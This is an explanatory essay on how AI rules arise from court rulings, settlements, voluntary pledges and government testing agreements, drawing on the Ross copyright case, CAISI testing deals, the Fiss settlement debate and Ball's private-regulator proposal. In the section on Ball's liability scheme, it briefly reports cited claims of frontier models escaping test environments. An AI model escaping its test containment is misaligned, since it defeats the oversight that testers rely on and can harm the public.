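# Private Agreements and Public Rulings in Setting the Rules for AI

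## What agreements, pledges and rulings are, and whom they bind

Companies that build advanced AI systems work under rules that legislatures write and rules that judges set when deciding lawsuits. Many more rules come from agreements, meaning any deal or pledge by which parties set a rule for themselves. These include legal settlements, public promises about safety, testing deals with governments, and contracts to supply software to an agency or an army.

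Two events of 2026 show how far apart these sources can be. On September 29 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, ruled on whether a start-up called Ross Intelligence could lawfully train an AI search engine on material from Westlaw, the legal database of its rival Thomson Reuters. It could not, held Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, an opinion that anyone can now read and any lawyer can cite. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on pre-deployment testing, in which a government body examines a model before its public release. The public has a description of those agreements, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and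 not their full terms. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the center's parent agency. By November the center had a longer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), but it announced the agreements as CAISI.)

### Rulings and precedent

A ruling is a court's decision with published reasons. It binds the parties to the case, and it is also a precedent if later courts must follow it or may rely on it in similar cases. In common-law systems such as those of the United States and England, a single decision by a higher court binds the courts below it. Those courts must follow the reasoning on which the result depended, but the judges' other remarks are only persuasive.

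A court's rank matters a great deal here, and the Ross case passed through both levels. The ABA Journal reported that the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind and ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write. He could do that because trial judges can usually revisit their rulings until the case ends. A trial ruling binds the parties, but another judge in the same court can disagree with it.

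The appeals court's decision reaches further, binding federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, as well as later three-judge panels of the same appeals court. Judges in California and New York, where many of the copyright suits against AI companies are pending, don't have to follow it but may find it persuasive. Only the full Third Circuit, the Supreme Court or an act of Congress can undo it. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

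Even a binding precedent may cover less than it first appears to. Courts mostly answer the questions that the parties raise. Ross never argued that Westlaw's indexing system was too unoriginal for copyright, so Montgomery-Reeves did not address that issue. The opinion also notes that Ross's search engine returned passages from existing court opinions and wrote nothing new. A company whose chatbot composes text can therefore argue that its case is different. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test almost at once how far the court's reasoning extends.

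Many court decisions do less than this one. Juries ordinarily return verdicts without reasons. Federal appeals courts label most of their opinions non-precedential, which means the public can read them but later panels need not follow them.

In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, the legal code is the primary source of law, and one ruling does not generally bind courts in later cases. However, a long line of consistent rulings carries great weight, and lower courts tend to follow the highest ones in practice. The law therefore loses somewhat less when a settlement prevents a ruling in France than when one does so in the United States. The difference is smaller for European Union law, including the EU's AI Act, because courts in every member state must follow the interpretations of the EU's Court of Justice.

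### Settlements, pledges and contracts

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal claim without a final judgment on it. Most settlements are private contracts that bind the people who sign them. The signatories don't have to explain the agreement to anyone, and they often agree to keep its terms confidential. If one side breaks the contract, the other can sue for breach.

Class actions complicate this, because in them a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people in the same position. Erichson (2009), in *Foreword*, his introduction to a symposium on settlement, points out that a class settlement binds no one until a judge has held a hearing and found it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". It then becomes a court judgment that binds every class member who did not opt out, including people who took no part in the bargaining. Erichson leaves open whether this is a settlement or a ruling.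 The judge's involvement may protect people from a bad deal, or the bargaining may have undermined the court's own work. A judge who approves a settlement explains why the deal is acceptable but, unlike in an ordinary ruling, need not decide which side was right about the law.

A consent order is a settlement between a company and a public authority, issued as an order and usually published. The company typically admits no wrongdoing but agrees to certain duties, and the authority can seek penalties if the company doesn't meet them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, generally publishes its proposed consent orders with a short explanation and takes comments for 30 days before making them final.

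A voluntary commitment is a company's public pledge that carries no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. The company alone drafts it and can usually amend or withdraw it. Breaking a pledge may still have legal consequences, because consumer-protection statutes forbid deceptive statements and an authority might treat a broken pledge as one. The authority would have to prove deception, which is harder than proving that the company broke its promise.

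Governments and companies that want to work together often start with a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation. These memoranda are often not legally binding, but some are, depending largely on the wording and on whether the signatories meant to bind themselves. A single memorandum can combine loose statements of intent with a confidentiality clause that a court would enforce.

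A procurement contract is a contract through which a government buys goods or services. In the United States, federal procurement rules supply many of the clauses, let losing bidders protest, and send disputes to specialized tribunals. The government generally discloses a contract's award and amount but seldom publishes its full text.

An other transaction agreement is a US government contract made outside the standard procurement rules. Congress allowed such agreements largely for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government work. The parties negotiate most of the terms and remedies, so the consequences of a broken promise depend heavily on what they wrote into the agreement. Military buyers of AI can use either these agreements or standard contracts.

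A "lab-government agreement" is a deal between one AI developer and one government body, whatever its legal form, so the term covers more than one of these categories. The deal could be a memorandum, a procurement contract or an other transaction agreement. An outsider who cannot see the text may be unable to tell which, and so may not know whether anyone could enforce it. The NIST announcement, for example, refers to "agreements", "collaborations" and "partnerships" without naming a legal form. It also mentions that the center had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce. Such deals are changed by renegotiation between the two sides, without a hearing or a vote.

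### Statutes and regulations, for comparison

Everything in the last group needs somebody's consent, but a statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, does not need the consent of the companies it governs. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers a statute gives it. American agencies must usually publish a draft, take comments and explain the final version, and a court can strike down a regulation if the explanation is poor.

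Testing AI models before release illustrates the difference between a voluntary arrangement and a binding law. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary review, with a 30-day window for the government to examine new models before developers release them to other trusted partners. An executive order of this kind instructs agencies and leaves companies free to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do so. It also lists a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would make evaluation before deployment mandatory for certain models.

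The table gives the usual position in the United States. Individual documents depart from it, agreements especially.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Is the text public? | Does it come with reasons? | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appellate ruling (precedential) | The parties, and lower courts in that court's territory | Yes, apart from sealed passages | Yes | The winning party, through the courts | Rehearing, a higher court, or often a new statute |
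| Trial ruling | The parties | Usually | Usually; juries give none | The winning party, through the courts | Reconsideration or appeal |
| Private settlement | Those who sign | Often not | No | Those who sign, by suing for breach | Consent of those who signed |
| Class settlement | The defendant and all class members who did not opt out | Yes, as a rule | On fairness, from the judge | The parties, through the court | A new agreement, with court approval |
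| Consent order | The company that agrees to it | Usually | Briefly | The public authority | A further order |
| Voluntary commitment | Usually no one, in law | Yes | Sometimes | No one directly | The company's own decision |
| Memorandum of understanding | Those who sign, if they meant it to | Sometimes | Rarely | Often no one | Renegotiation or withdrawal |
| Procurement contract | The agency and the vendor | Rarely in full | No | Either party, through contract tribunals and courts | Amendment; the agency can also end it |
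| Other transaction agreement | The agency and the company | Rarely in full | No | Either party, largely by the remedies they negotiated | As its terms allow |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Yes | Optional, though debates leave a record | Agencies, prosecutors or private parties, as it provides | A new statute; courts can strike it down |
| Regulation | Everyone within its scope | Yes | Yes | The agency, sometimes private parties | New rulemaking, a statute or a court |

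### Accountability and public reasoning

Two of the table's columns, on reasons and on enforcement, correspond to two things that people want from a rule and easily run together.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose a consequence. A company that answers a journalist's questions out of courtesy is not accountable to the journalist, who can publish an unflattering story but cannot compel an answer. A fine is not accountability in this sense either if nobody had to explain their conduct first.

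Public reasoning means giving reasons that outsiders can read, contest and rely on. The Ross ruling did not meet that description on its first day, because the court announced the result while its reasoning was still under seal, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). For a short time, the decision was binding but outsiders could not read or contest the reasons for it. The article also described the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a license.

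By October 2, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the nonprofit Authors Alliance, had attacked the court's reasoning on merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect a form of words when there are very few ways to express the idea. Six days later, Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), a blog post for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treated the same opinion's fair-use analysis as a warning to companies whose systems generate text or images. Neither group was a party to the lawsuit, but both could use the court's reasons in their own arguments.

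A rule can be open to public scrutiny without being enforceable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a company publishes a pledge to test every new model for thirty days before release and carefully explains why thirty days are necessary, but then releases a model after five. Reporters can quote the pledge and rival experts can criticize the reasons for it, but nobody has a contract to sue on. Suppose a second company promises the same thirty days in a secret contract that lets a government ministry withhold a fee if the company cuts the testing short. When this company also stops after five days, the ministry demands an explanation and withholds the fee. Nobody else learns that the rule existed, so outsiders can't judge whether thirty days was sensible.

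The second company is accountable, but only to the ministry. If officials would rather have the model early, they can waive the testing clause, and the people it was meant to protect will have no say and probably won't know. It therefore matters in every agreement, including enforceable ones, to whom the company is accountable.

People disagree about who should decide questions about AI. Some prefer public rulings to private settlements because a judge has to justify the result on principle. The legal scholar Owen Fiss made a general case for this view in 1984. Others favor agreements because they think the parties know the facts and can reach workable terms sooner than a court can. A third group would leave the main choices to legislatures, whose members answer to voters, rather than let contracts or lawsuits make policy by default. A fourth accepts agreements as a source of rules, provided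 that the parties publish them and a public body supervises how they work.

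## The case for public rulings over private settlement

In the early 1980s many leaders of the American legal profession wanted fewer trials. Derek Bok, then president of Harvard, urged law schools to train students more in reconciliation and less in combat. A 1983 change to the federal rules of civil procedure made settlement an explicit purpose of the conferences that judges hold before trial. A committee then proposed that anyone who refused a settlement offer and did worse in court should pay the other side's lawyers. Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, replied that settling a lawsuit is much like plea bargaining in a criminal case, because it reduces the court's caseload but justice may not be done.

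Fiss thought his opponents had the wrong picture of a lawsuit. They imagined two neighbors who quarrel over a boundary, fail to agree and ask a stranger to decide. If lawsuits were like that, an agreement would usually be better than a judgment, since it costs less and both neighbors accept it. But Fiss disputed four assumptions behind this picture: that the two sides are about equally strong, that each speaks for itself, that the judge's work ends with the decision, and that nobody else has a stake in the answer.

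### Unequal bargaining power

Many lawsuits set a person with little money against a large organization. Fiss's examples are a member of a racial minority who accuses the local police of brutality and a worker who sues a big corporation over an injury. He points out that a settlement reflects what each side can afford as well as what both sides expect a court to award. The poorer side may lack the money to find out what its claim is worth, or may need cash so badly that it accepts too little.

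A poorer party may also be unable to pay for a trial, and settling may not spare it the expense. Suppose a worker would probably win $100,000 at trial but would spend $40,000 to get it. An employer who knows this can offer $60,000, so the worker bears the cost of a trial even without having one. According to Fiss, lawyers who work for a share of the winnings don't solve the problem, because they take a large cut and accept only some kinds of cases.

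Fiss admits that money helps at trial too, but a judge can partly offset that advantage by questioning witnesses, calling new ones or inviting outsiders to take part. In a case about conditions in Texas prisons, the judge ordered the federal government to join and investigate the prisoners' complaints. Fiss concedes that such steps probably make only a small difference.

Critics have focused on that concession. Moffitt (2009), in *Three Things To Be Against ("Settlement" Not Included)*, notes that much of a modern lawsuit takes place in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, where a judge offers the poorer side little practical protection. Menkel-Meadow (1995), in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?*, adds that mediators have thought harder than judges about how to handle an imbalance between the parties.

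Moffitt also doubts that money and power are the same thing. A friend of his, a public employee, asked for paternity leave, and his boss wanted to think about it. When the friend mentioned that state law entitled him to the leave and that his wife was a law professor, the boss gave in. The friend had almost all the power in that conversation, and because they settled the matter on the spot, he got his leave while his daughter was still a baby. Moffitt accepts that the boss gave in largely because of the threat of a lawsuit. This seems to deserve more weight than he gives it, since the friend's strong bargaining position came from law that was already clear.

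### Consent on behalf of other people

Unlike the neighbors in the boundary dispute, the people who sign settlements often act for others. A chief executive may settle to keep embarrassing facts from shareholders, and a union president may settle to stay in power. A government's position can also change when its officials do. The US Justice Department negotiated a consent decree (a settlement that a court enters as its order) under which Birmingham, Alabama, adopted an affirmative action policy. In March 1984 the department announced that it would support white city employees who were challenging the policy.

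Some groups have no officers. Fiss's example is everyone who bought a Cuisinart food processor between 1972 and 1982, a group that lawyers put together to make the claim large enough to be worth their time. The person who represents such a group in court is usually self-appointed.

A judge has to approve a class settlement, but Fiss doubts that this solves the problem. The judge cannot find out whether hundreds of thousands of class members agree, and instead compares the deal with the judgment a trial might have produced. The judge has to do this without a trial, and neither side has much reason to expose the other's weak points, because both want the deal approved.

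In "Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?", Menkel-Meadow objects that parties owe the rest of society a ruling only if their dispute belongs to the public once somebody files it in court. Otherwise, they may end it as they like. She suspects that critics of settlement care more about institutions than about the people in the case. Someone who sues over sexual harassment, for example, may not want a painful experience used to set a precedent. Menkel-Meadow also arbitrated claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users. She found that private hearings let claimants tell very personal stories directly to someone from the other side, which some of them would have been less willing to do in public.

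This argument is persuasive for people who speak for themselves, but it is weak for the Cuisinart buyers, most of whom never chose anything. Moffitt comes closer to answering Fiss on that point by observing that courts also leave people out. Their rules on who may join a case can exclude people with a real interest in, for example, the water of the Snake River or the habitat of the spotted owl. Negotiators may invite these people but don't have to.

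### Supervising a deal after the parties sign it

A judge's decision may be only the start of the court's work. Divorced parents come back to argue about custody, and some school desegregation cases had been open for twenty or thirty years when Fiss wrote. Sooner or later one side asks the judge to change the order. If the case went to trial, the judge can look up what the court found and why it acted, but a settled case has no such findings.

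Fiss's best example is a 1920 consent decree that governed the American meatpacking industry for almost half a century. In 1960 a judge had to decide whether the danger that had prompted the decree had passed. No court had established what that danger was, so he had to reconstruct it.

Fiss also thinks judges enforce settlements less firmly than their own rulings. After a settlement over Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities, the state legislature refused to fund the committee that oversaw the reforms, and a federal appeals court would not hold the governor in contempt.

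Some observers, however, believe that defendants are more likely to obey an order they agreed to. Fiss answers in a footnote that such orders may simply demand less of them. He could well be right, but his examples are too few to decide this question of fact.

### Justice, peace and the public's share in a ruling

Fiss's last and most ambitious argument is about the role of judges. They are public officials who draw their power from public law, and he thinks their job is to work out what the values in the Constitution and the statutes mean and then make reality fit them. A school board and a group of parents might settle a lawsuit and live peacefully while the schools remained unequal. Fiss would not force them to keep litigating. He claims only that society loses something when they settle, "a price it does not know it is paying".

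Fiss rejects the idea of sending desegregation suits to trial and letting car accident cases settle, because the features that make a settlement troubling, such as a gap in wealth or an unanswered legal question, don't depend on the subject of the case. Menkel-Meadow partly agreed after two months of mediating car accident claims in Los Angeles. The sums were small, but the cases still raised public questions. Lawyers argued about how the race of jurors would affect an award and whether anyone in the city really slows down at a yellow light, and insurers suspected widespread fraud.

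The philosopher David Luban made a more moderate version of the argument in *Settlements and the Erosion of the Public Realm* (1995). Luban treats rulings as a public good, meaning something that people can use without paying for it or using it up. In the Ross case, Thomson Reuters and Ross paid their own lawyers, and now every company that builds a search tool can read the court's reasons for free. Companies deciding whether to settle will consider their own costs and risks but have little reason to consider the benefit to others, so they will produce fewer rulings than the public would want. Lederman (2000), in *Precedent Lost*, put the share of cases filed in court that settle at about 90 percent. Economists disagree about how much the law suffers as a result.

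People who settle also need rulings, because rulings make the law clearer. Moffitt writes that he has never met anyone in a mediation who complained that the law was too clear.

According to Menkel-Meadow, Luban accepts that a modern society needs settlements. He also thinks that too many rulings can do harm, because judges start to contradict each other and lawyers can find support for almost any position. He objects mainly to secret settlements, which hide both the outcome and the facts that each side obtained from the other, so the next plaintiff has to pay to uncover those facts again. Luban borrows a test from Immanuel Kant, which holds that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it would fail once its principle became public.

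Menkel-Meadow thinks the test is too strict. The talks at Camp David, and those in Norway between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, would have collapsed if held in public. Parties who feared exposure in court would also hire private judges, and the public would then learn even less. She prefers clear standards for judging both the process and the outcome of important settlements, especially those that need a court's approval.

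She also questions whether the law should be the measure of a just result. Private bargaining helped the law develop on joint custody, which began as a compromise between divorcing parents who found the existing rule too harsh. Some states later wrote it into law.

In *For Reconciliation*, a 1985 reply to Fiss, the law professors Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer objected on religious grounds. Fiss had described settlement as a truce, but they had in mind something better, in which people repair a relationship and work out together what justice between them requires. On this view, justice is not mainly something that governments hand out. The objection is strongest within a family, a congregation or a small town, where the parties have a relationship to repair, and much weaker when the parties are a food processor company and its customers.

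Two participants in the 2009 Fordham symposium, whose papers Erichson summarizes, made a more practical case. Kenneth Feinberg, a mediator of large disputes, reported that the people who use the courts don't want trials. He thinks an active judge who brings many voices into a case would serve Fiss's aims better, even if the case then settles. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge, presided over the lawsuit by Vietnam veterans who blamed their illnesses on the herbicide Agent Orange. He believes the veterans would probably have lost at trial, and that the settlement was therefore more just.

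Agent Orange is a hard case for Fiss, because a principled ruling might have left sick people with nothing. A defender could reply that if the evidence was too weak, the public should have heard a court explain why. Probably few veterans would have preferred that explanation to a settlement. But Weinstein does not think every case is like this one. He had worked as a lawyer on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court held school segregation unconstitutional, and he says settlement was not possible there.

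### Was it a prediction about the 1980s?

Cohen (2009), in *Revisiting Against Settlement*, reads Fiss's essay as a claim about the United States of the 1980s, when faith in markets was rising, rather than as the claim most readers have found in it, that settlement can never serve public values. On her reading, Fiss predicted that a turn toward private bargaining there would weaken public support for redistributive justice. As evidence, she cites his later writing on other countries, in which he welcomed some forms of public deliberation outside the courts. If Cohen is right, whether a dispute is handled in court or by negotiation matters less than whether the people involved reason about what is right or only bargain over their interests. Bilsky and Fisher, in *Rethinking Settlement*, also reject the common assumption that settlements are private by nature.

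Fiss's own account only partly supports Cohen. In *The History of an Idea*, Fiss (2009) connects the fashion for settlement with the rise of market thinking. But he traces his own view to the 1960s, when he was a young lawyer in the Justice Department's civil rights division, and to two judges he watched in that job.

By 1966, Judge Frank Johnson of Montgomery, Alabama, was in effect running the desegregation of almost all the state's school districts. His neighbors shunned him and the governor scorned him. He was very reluctant to punish officials for contempt, and instead tried to earn obedience by listening to every grievance, hearing everyone affected, trying the facts in open court and justifying his decisions on principle. Fiss calls these duties "the strictures of public reason" and thinks a judge's authority comes from them.

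Judge Ben Green was hearing a case in Cleveland that Fiss had brought against an electricians' union for racial discrimination. Before the two sides finished exchanging evidence, Green called the lawyers into his office and told them he would probably find discrimination but would order less than the government wanted. The union was ready to settle on those terms, but Fiss refused. Green then ruled as he had said he would, and a higher court promptly reversed him.

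Fiss later called the first part of his 1984 essay, with its arguments about power, consent and later supervision, "labored". He kept the argument about justice and made it stricter, holding that judges should not even approve class settlements or consent decrees, because calling a deal reasonable is different from deciding what justice requires. A serious drawback of this position is that it would have left the Agent Orange veterans with a trial they would probably have lost.

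### Applying the arguments to AI

None of these authors was writing about AI, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. Fiss's arguments apply much as he made them when an AI company settles a copyright suit or pays a family that blames a chatbot for harm to a child, because these disputes involve a plaintiff, a legal claim and a court. But an agreement between a lab and the government, such as one of CAISI's testing deals, usually involves no lawsuit, claimant or judge.

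Fiss's argument about unequal bargaining power is weaker when applied to AI. The largest developers can afford any lawyer, and neither they nor the government will accept a bad deal because they urgently need money. A small developer that hopes for government contracts may find it hard to refuse a deal, but it is still in a much stronger position than Fiss's injured worker.

The part of the argument about information still applies, but the government is now the weaker side. A developer knows its own model better than any outside tester. Officials who don't know what to ask for may accept less access than they need, just as a poor plaintiff may accept too little money. They also can't point to a clear legal right, as Moffitt's friend did, because the federal review of new models is voluntary.

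**Consent.** The argument about consent is stronger for testing agreements in one way. Members of a class can object to a settlement at a hearing and can often opt out, but the people who will use a model or live with its effects, many of them in other countries, can do neither. The argument is weaker in another way, because government officials have a better claim to speak for the public than a self-appointed class representative like the Cuisinart buyer has. However, their successors or superiors may want something else, as happened in Birmingham and with CAISI's renegotiated partnerships.

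A class settlement takes away the legal claims of people who never took part, while a testing agreement ordinarily leaves those claims intact. Outsiders to a testing agreement lose a say in the rule, but they can still sue the developer if a tested model harms them.

**Later supervision.** The worry behind Fiss's complaint is more serious for testing agreements, although the complaint doesn't literally apply because no judge supervises them. The judge in the meatpacking case at least had a public decree to work from. A term in a testing agreement may need revision within months, as new models appear, and the officials who inherit it may have no record of which danger it was meant to prevent. They could then drop a precaution that still matters or keep one that is useless. The parties could fix much of this by recording their reasons and test results when they sign, so the argument counts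 more against poorly documented agreements than against agreements in general.

**Public values.** The kind of agreement matters most for this argument. Fair use is part of a statute, so when a copyright suit settles, a court loses a chance to interpret it. But no federal statute says how many days a government should spend testing a new model, or for which dangers. A testing agreement hardly deprives the courts of a chance to rule on those questions, because a judge would have no statute to interpret and nobody could have brought the questions to court.

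Contracts for military or police use fall somewhere in between. If an agency used an AI system to search people's private messages, the Constitution would certainly bear on the search, and a court could rule on how it applies. But someone with the right to sue would first have to find out about the search.

How much of Fiss's view applies to AI therefore depends on how one reads it. Fiss himself reserves this kind of public reason for courts, so his view offers little where no court is involved. On Cohen's reading, one can ask officials who negotiate with AI developers to meet something like Judge Johnson's standards by hearing the people affected, establishing the facts openly and publishing a justification. Her reading is more useful for AI, although Fiss's later essay does not fully fit it.

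### The limits of waiting for a court

The weakest point in the case for rulings, which Fiss himself mentions, is that courts are "reactive institutions" and decide only what someone brings to them. In the American federal courts, that person must show an injury that has already happened or is about to happen. Governments test AI models before release to catch dangers that have not yet hurt anybody, and such dangers rarely give anyone grounds to sue.

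Courts are also slow, and they decide only the case before them. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross stopped offering its search engine early the next year, and the appeals court ruled in September 2026. The opinion covers that discontinued product, not the chatbots that most of the industry now sells.

Even *Brown*, the ruling Fiss admires most, took a long time to change much. When he joined the Justice Department in 1966, twelve years after the Supreme Court's first decision in the case, about 2,000 Southern school districts were still openly defying it.

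## The case for settling AI questions by agreement

The long delay after *Brown* was unusual, but waiting for a court is a burden in ordinary cases too. Issacharoff and Klonoff (2009) base their defense of settlement on these ordinary cases in *The Public Value of Settlement*. They think Fiss had lawsuits like *Brown* in mind, whereas most people who go to court want money for an injury or a loss. In their view, a legal system does justice when it compensates large numbers of these people reasonably quickly and treats similar claims alike.

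### Settlements after mass harm

The best example for supporters of settlement is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The drug raised the rate of heart attacks and strokes among the millions of people who took it, but a single user could rarely prove that Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack. Merck won twelve of the first trials and users won five, with two mistrials. A user's chances depended partly on the town, the jury and the lawyer. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 claims, and an administrator assessed each one from medical records. The lawyer who had won $253 million for a client in the first trial supported the deal.

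A settlement can also include terms a judge could not impose. In 2000 Coca-Cola settled a race discrimination suit by 2,200 current and former Black employees. It paid $192.5 million and accepted a seven-member task force whose recommendations bound the company unless a court excused it. The judge remarked that this probably went further than anything he could have ordered after a trial. In their settlement with 46 states, the tobacco companies agreed to stop using cartoons in advertising and sponsoring concerts. A court that ordered the same thing would have run into the constitutional protection of free speech.

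Issacharoff and Klonoff respond to Fiss's concern about unequal power by pointing to the growth since 1984 of rich law firms that represent plaintiffs. They take his concern about consent more seriously but doubt that a trial solves the problem. Class members can object to a settlement, but the unnamed members played little or no part in a Florida tobacco trial held on behalf of some 700,000 people.

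They also rely on a theory of why cases settle. Suppose someone sues a company for $1 million, and each side would spend $100,000 on a trial. If both think the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, the claim is worth $500,000. The plaintiff gains by accepting anything above $400,000 and the company gains by paying anything below $600,000, so they will probably settle near the average result the law would produce. But if the plaintiff expects a 70 percent chance of winning and the company thinks it is 30 percent, the plaintiff will want at least $600,000 and the company will offer at most $400,000, so the case goes to trial. Clear law therefore encourages settlement and lets the courts focus on the uncertain cases.

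Federal trial judges have little time to spare. In the year to September 2008, they received about 394 new civil cases each. The courts took in more than 267,000 new cases but completed only 5,283 civil trials, and over 21,000 cases had been waiting for at least three years.

The theory supports agreement less well when the law is unclear, as much of the law on AI is. A company and a plaintiff who settle before any court has ruled have no average result to base the settlement on, so the amount will depend more on their budgets and tolerance for risk than on the law. Issacharoff and Klonoff also concede that there may be no substitute for a formal judgment in some civil rights cases.

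### Ball's licensed private regulators

In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, policy analyst Dean Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to govern AI and that governments should generally avoid pursuing goals they cannot define. For now, he wants the United States to rely on private governance at least as much as on laws and regulations. He uses the term for all rule-setting and enforcement outside government, including the work of insurers and standards bodies, and he does not want AI companies to do it alone.

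The essay announced that Ball would study the subject for Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. His detailed proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), followed in April 2025. Under the proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license several competing private regulators, each of which would publish safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join and which regulator to use, and that regulator would audit them once a year.

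In return, the developer would get protection from tort law, the law that lets injured people sue for negligence and similar wrongs. If a customer misused a certified model to hurt somebody, the victim could not sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private regulator could withdraw the protection from a developer that broke its standards.

Developers might flock to the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent regulator's license, which would immediately end the protection of every company that regulator had certified. Careful companies would then have good reason to avoid lax regulators. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. Officials might also be unwilling to use it if one regulator had certified most of the large developers, because canceling its license would expose them all to lawsuits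 at once.

The more serious objection is that the agreement takes rights from people who never joined it. If a fraudster uses a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim loses the right to sue the developer. Ball replies that fraud victims can't sue the telephone company either, and that no company could pay for everything people do with a technology as general as intelligence. He would consider a narrower protection, such as one that stops at $500 million of damage or one that presumes the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise.

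The comparison with telephones is weak. A telephone company can't build a line that blocks fraudulent calls, but a developer can train a model to refuse and can monitor for suspicious requests. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. His exceptions matter, though, because a developer would remain liable if its own model escaped from a test and harmed someone. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, calls the risks of frontier models real and cites recent escapes from test environments.

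Ball's scheme needs a statute to create the commission and change tort law, so it does not rely on agreements alone. The four arguments behind it are more general, and people also use them to defend much looser arrangements.

### Speed

AI models change faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules. For example, a framework designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, according to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Ball gives a more telling example. Many proposals applied only to models above some threshold, often based on the computing power used in training. Developers then began to make "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly among the most advanced.

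Ball favors making government faster up to a point, but he thinks much of its slowness is deliberate. Governments can imprison people and take their property, so people need to know in advance what the law forbids, and officials should not be free to keep changing it. Private bodies have no such powers and can experiment more safely. This is a good argument for ordinary standards bodies, but it is less convincing for the regulators Ball proposes, because a body that decides whether victims may sue is exercising some of the state's power.

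Agreements are also fast because few people take part. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* criticized the talks behind an earlier set of White House commitments because large technology companies seemed to dominate them, with academics and civil society groups largely absent. Ball answers that private bodies should include a wide range of people, follow clear transparency rules and work under government oversight. These measures seem right, but they would take time, and a body that listened to everyone affected might be only somewhat quicker than an agency.

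### What developers know

Because developers know their own models best, officials tend to defer to them. Ball expects private regulators to narrow this knowledge gap because they could hire specialists and adopt new tools more easily than government can, though he concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes have hired able staff. Funding may be a bigger problem for agencies than hiring. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, but Congress has underfunded it, and its computer systems are outdated.

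Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) found in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer, which is an encouraging precedent for AI. But airlines and nuclear plants also answer to powerful public regulators, so these cases mostly show that industry bodies can add to public regulation.

The people who know most about AI also have the most to gain from favorable rules. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). By September their companies were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

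They may well be sincere, but a $5 million test is trivial for Google and could ruin a small competitor. The tobacco settlement raised a similar concern. Issacharoff and Klonoff cite the legal scholar Richard Nagareda, who noted that its terms restricted new competitors and questioned whether a state-protected cartel was a credible way to improve public health.

Defenders reply that companies can capture a public regulator too. Ball adds that a single powerful agency would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who might want to slow AI down to protect their own work. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, points out that technology companies already shape policy through opaque lobbying. A formal public process would at least give outsiders a role.

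Ball's main remedy is competition between private regulators. This should discourage them from piling up pointless requirements, but it also gives them more reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they judge the risk.

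### Trial and error

If nobody knows the right rules yet, the first attempt will probably be wrong, so it should be easy to replace. Ball thinks court rulings are too hard to replace. Judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, and they decide whatever case comes before them. He fears that "one bad ruling" could set the American industry back much more than a month while it competes with China.

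He may be overestimating this danger. He complains in the same paper that very few tort cases reach trial and almost none produce a precedent, which makes a disastrous precedent less likely. Even a bad precedent would bind only some courts, and a legislature could override it.

The constructive half of the argument is stronger. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a cycle in which companies make a promise, work out how to keep it and turn the result into normal practice. Legislators can then make that practice compulsory, perhaps with additions. Even before they do, someone suing for negligence can cite the practice as evidence of what a careful company does.

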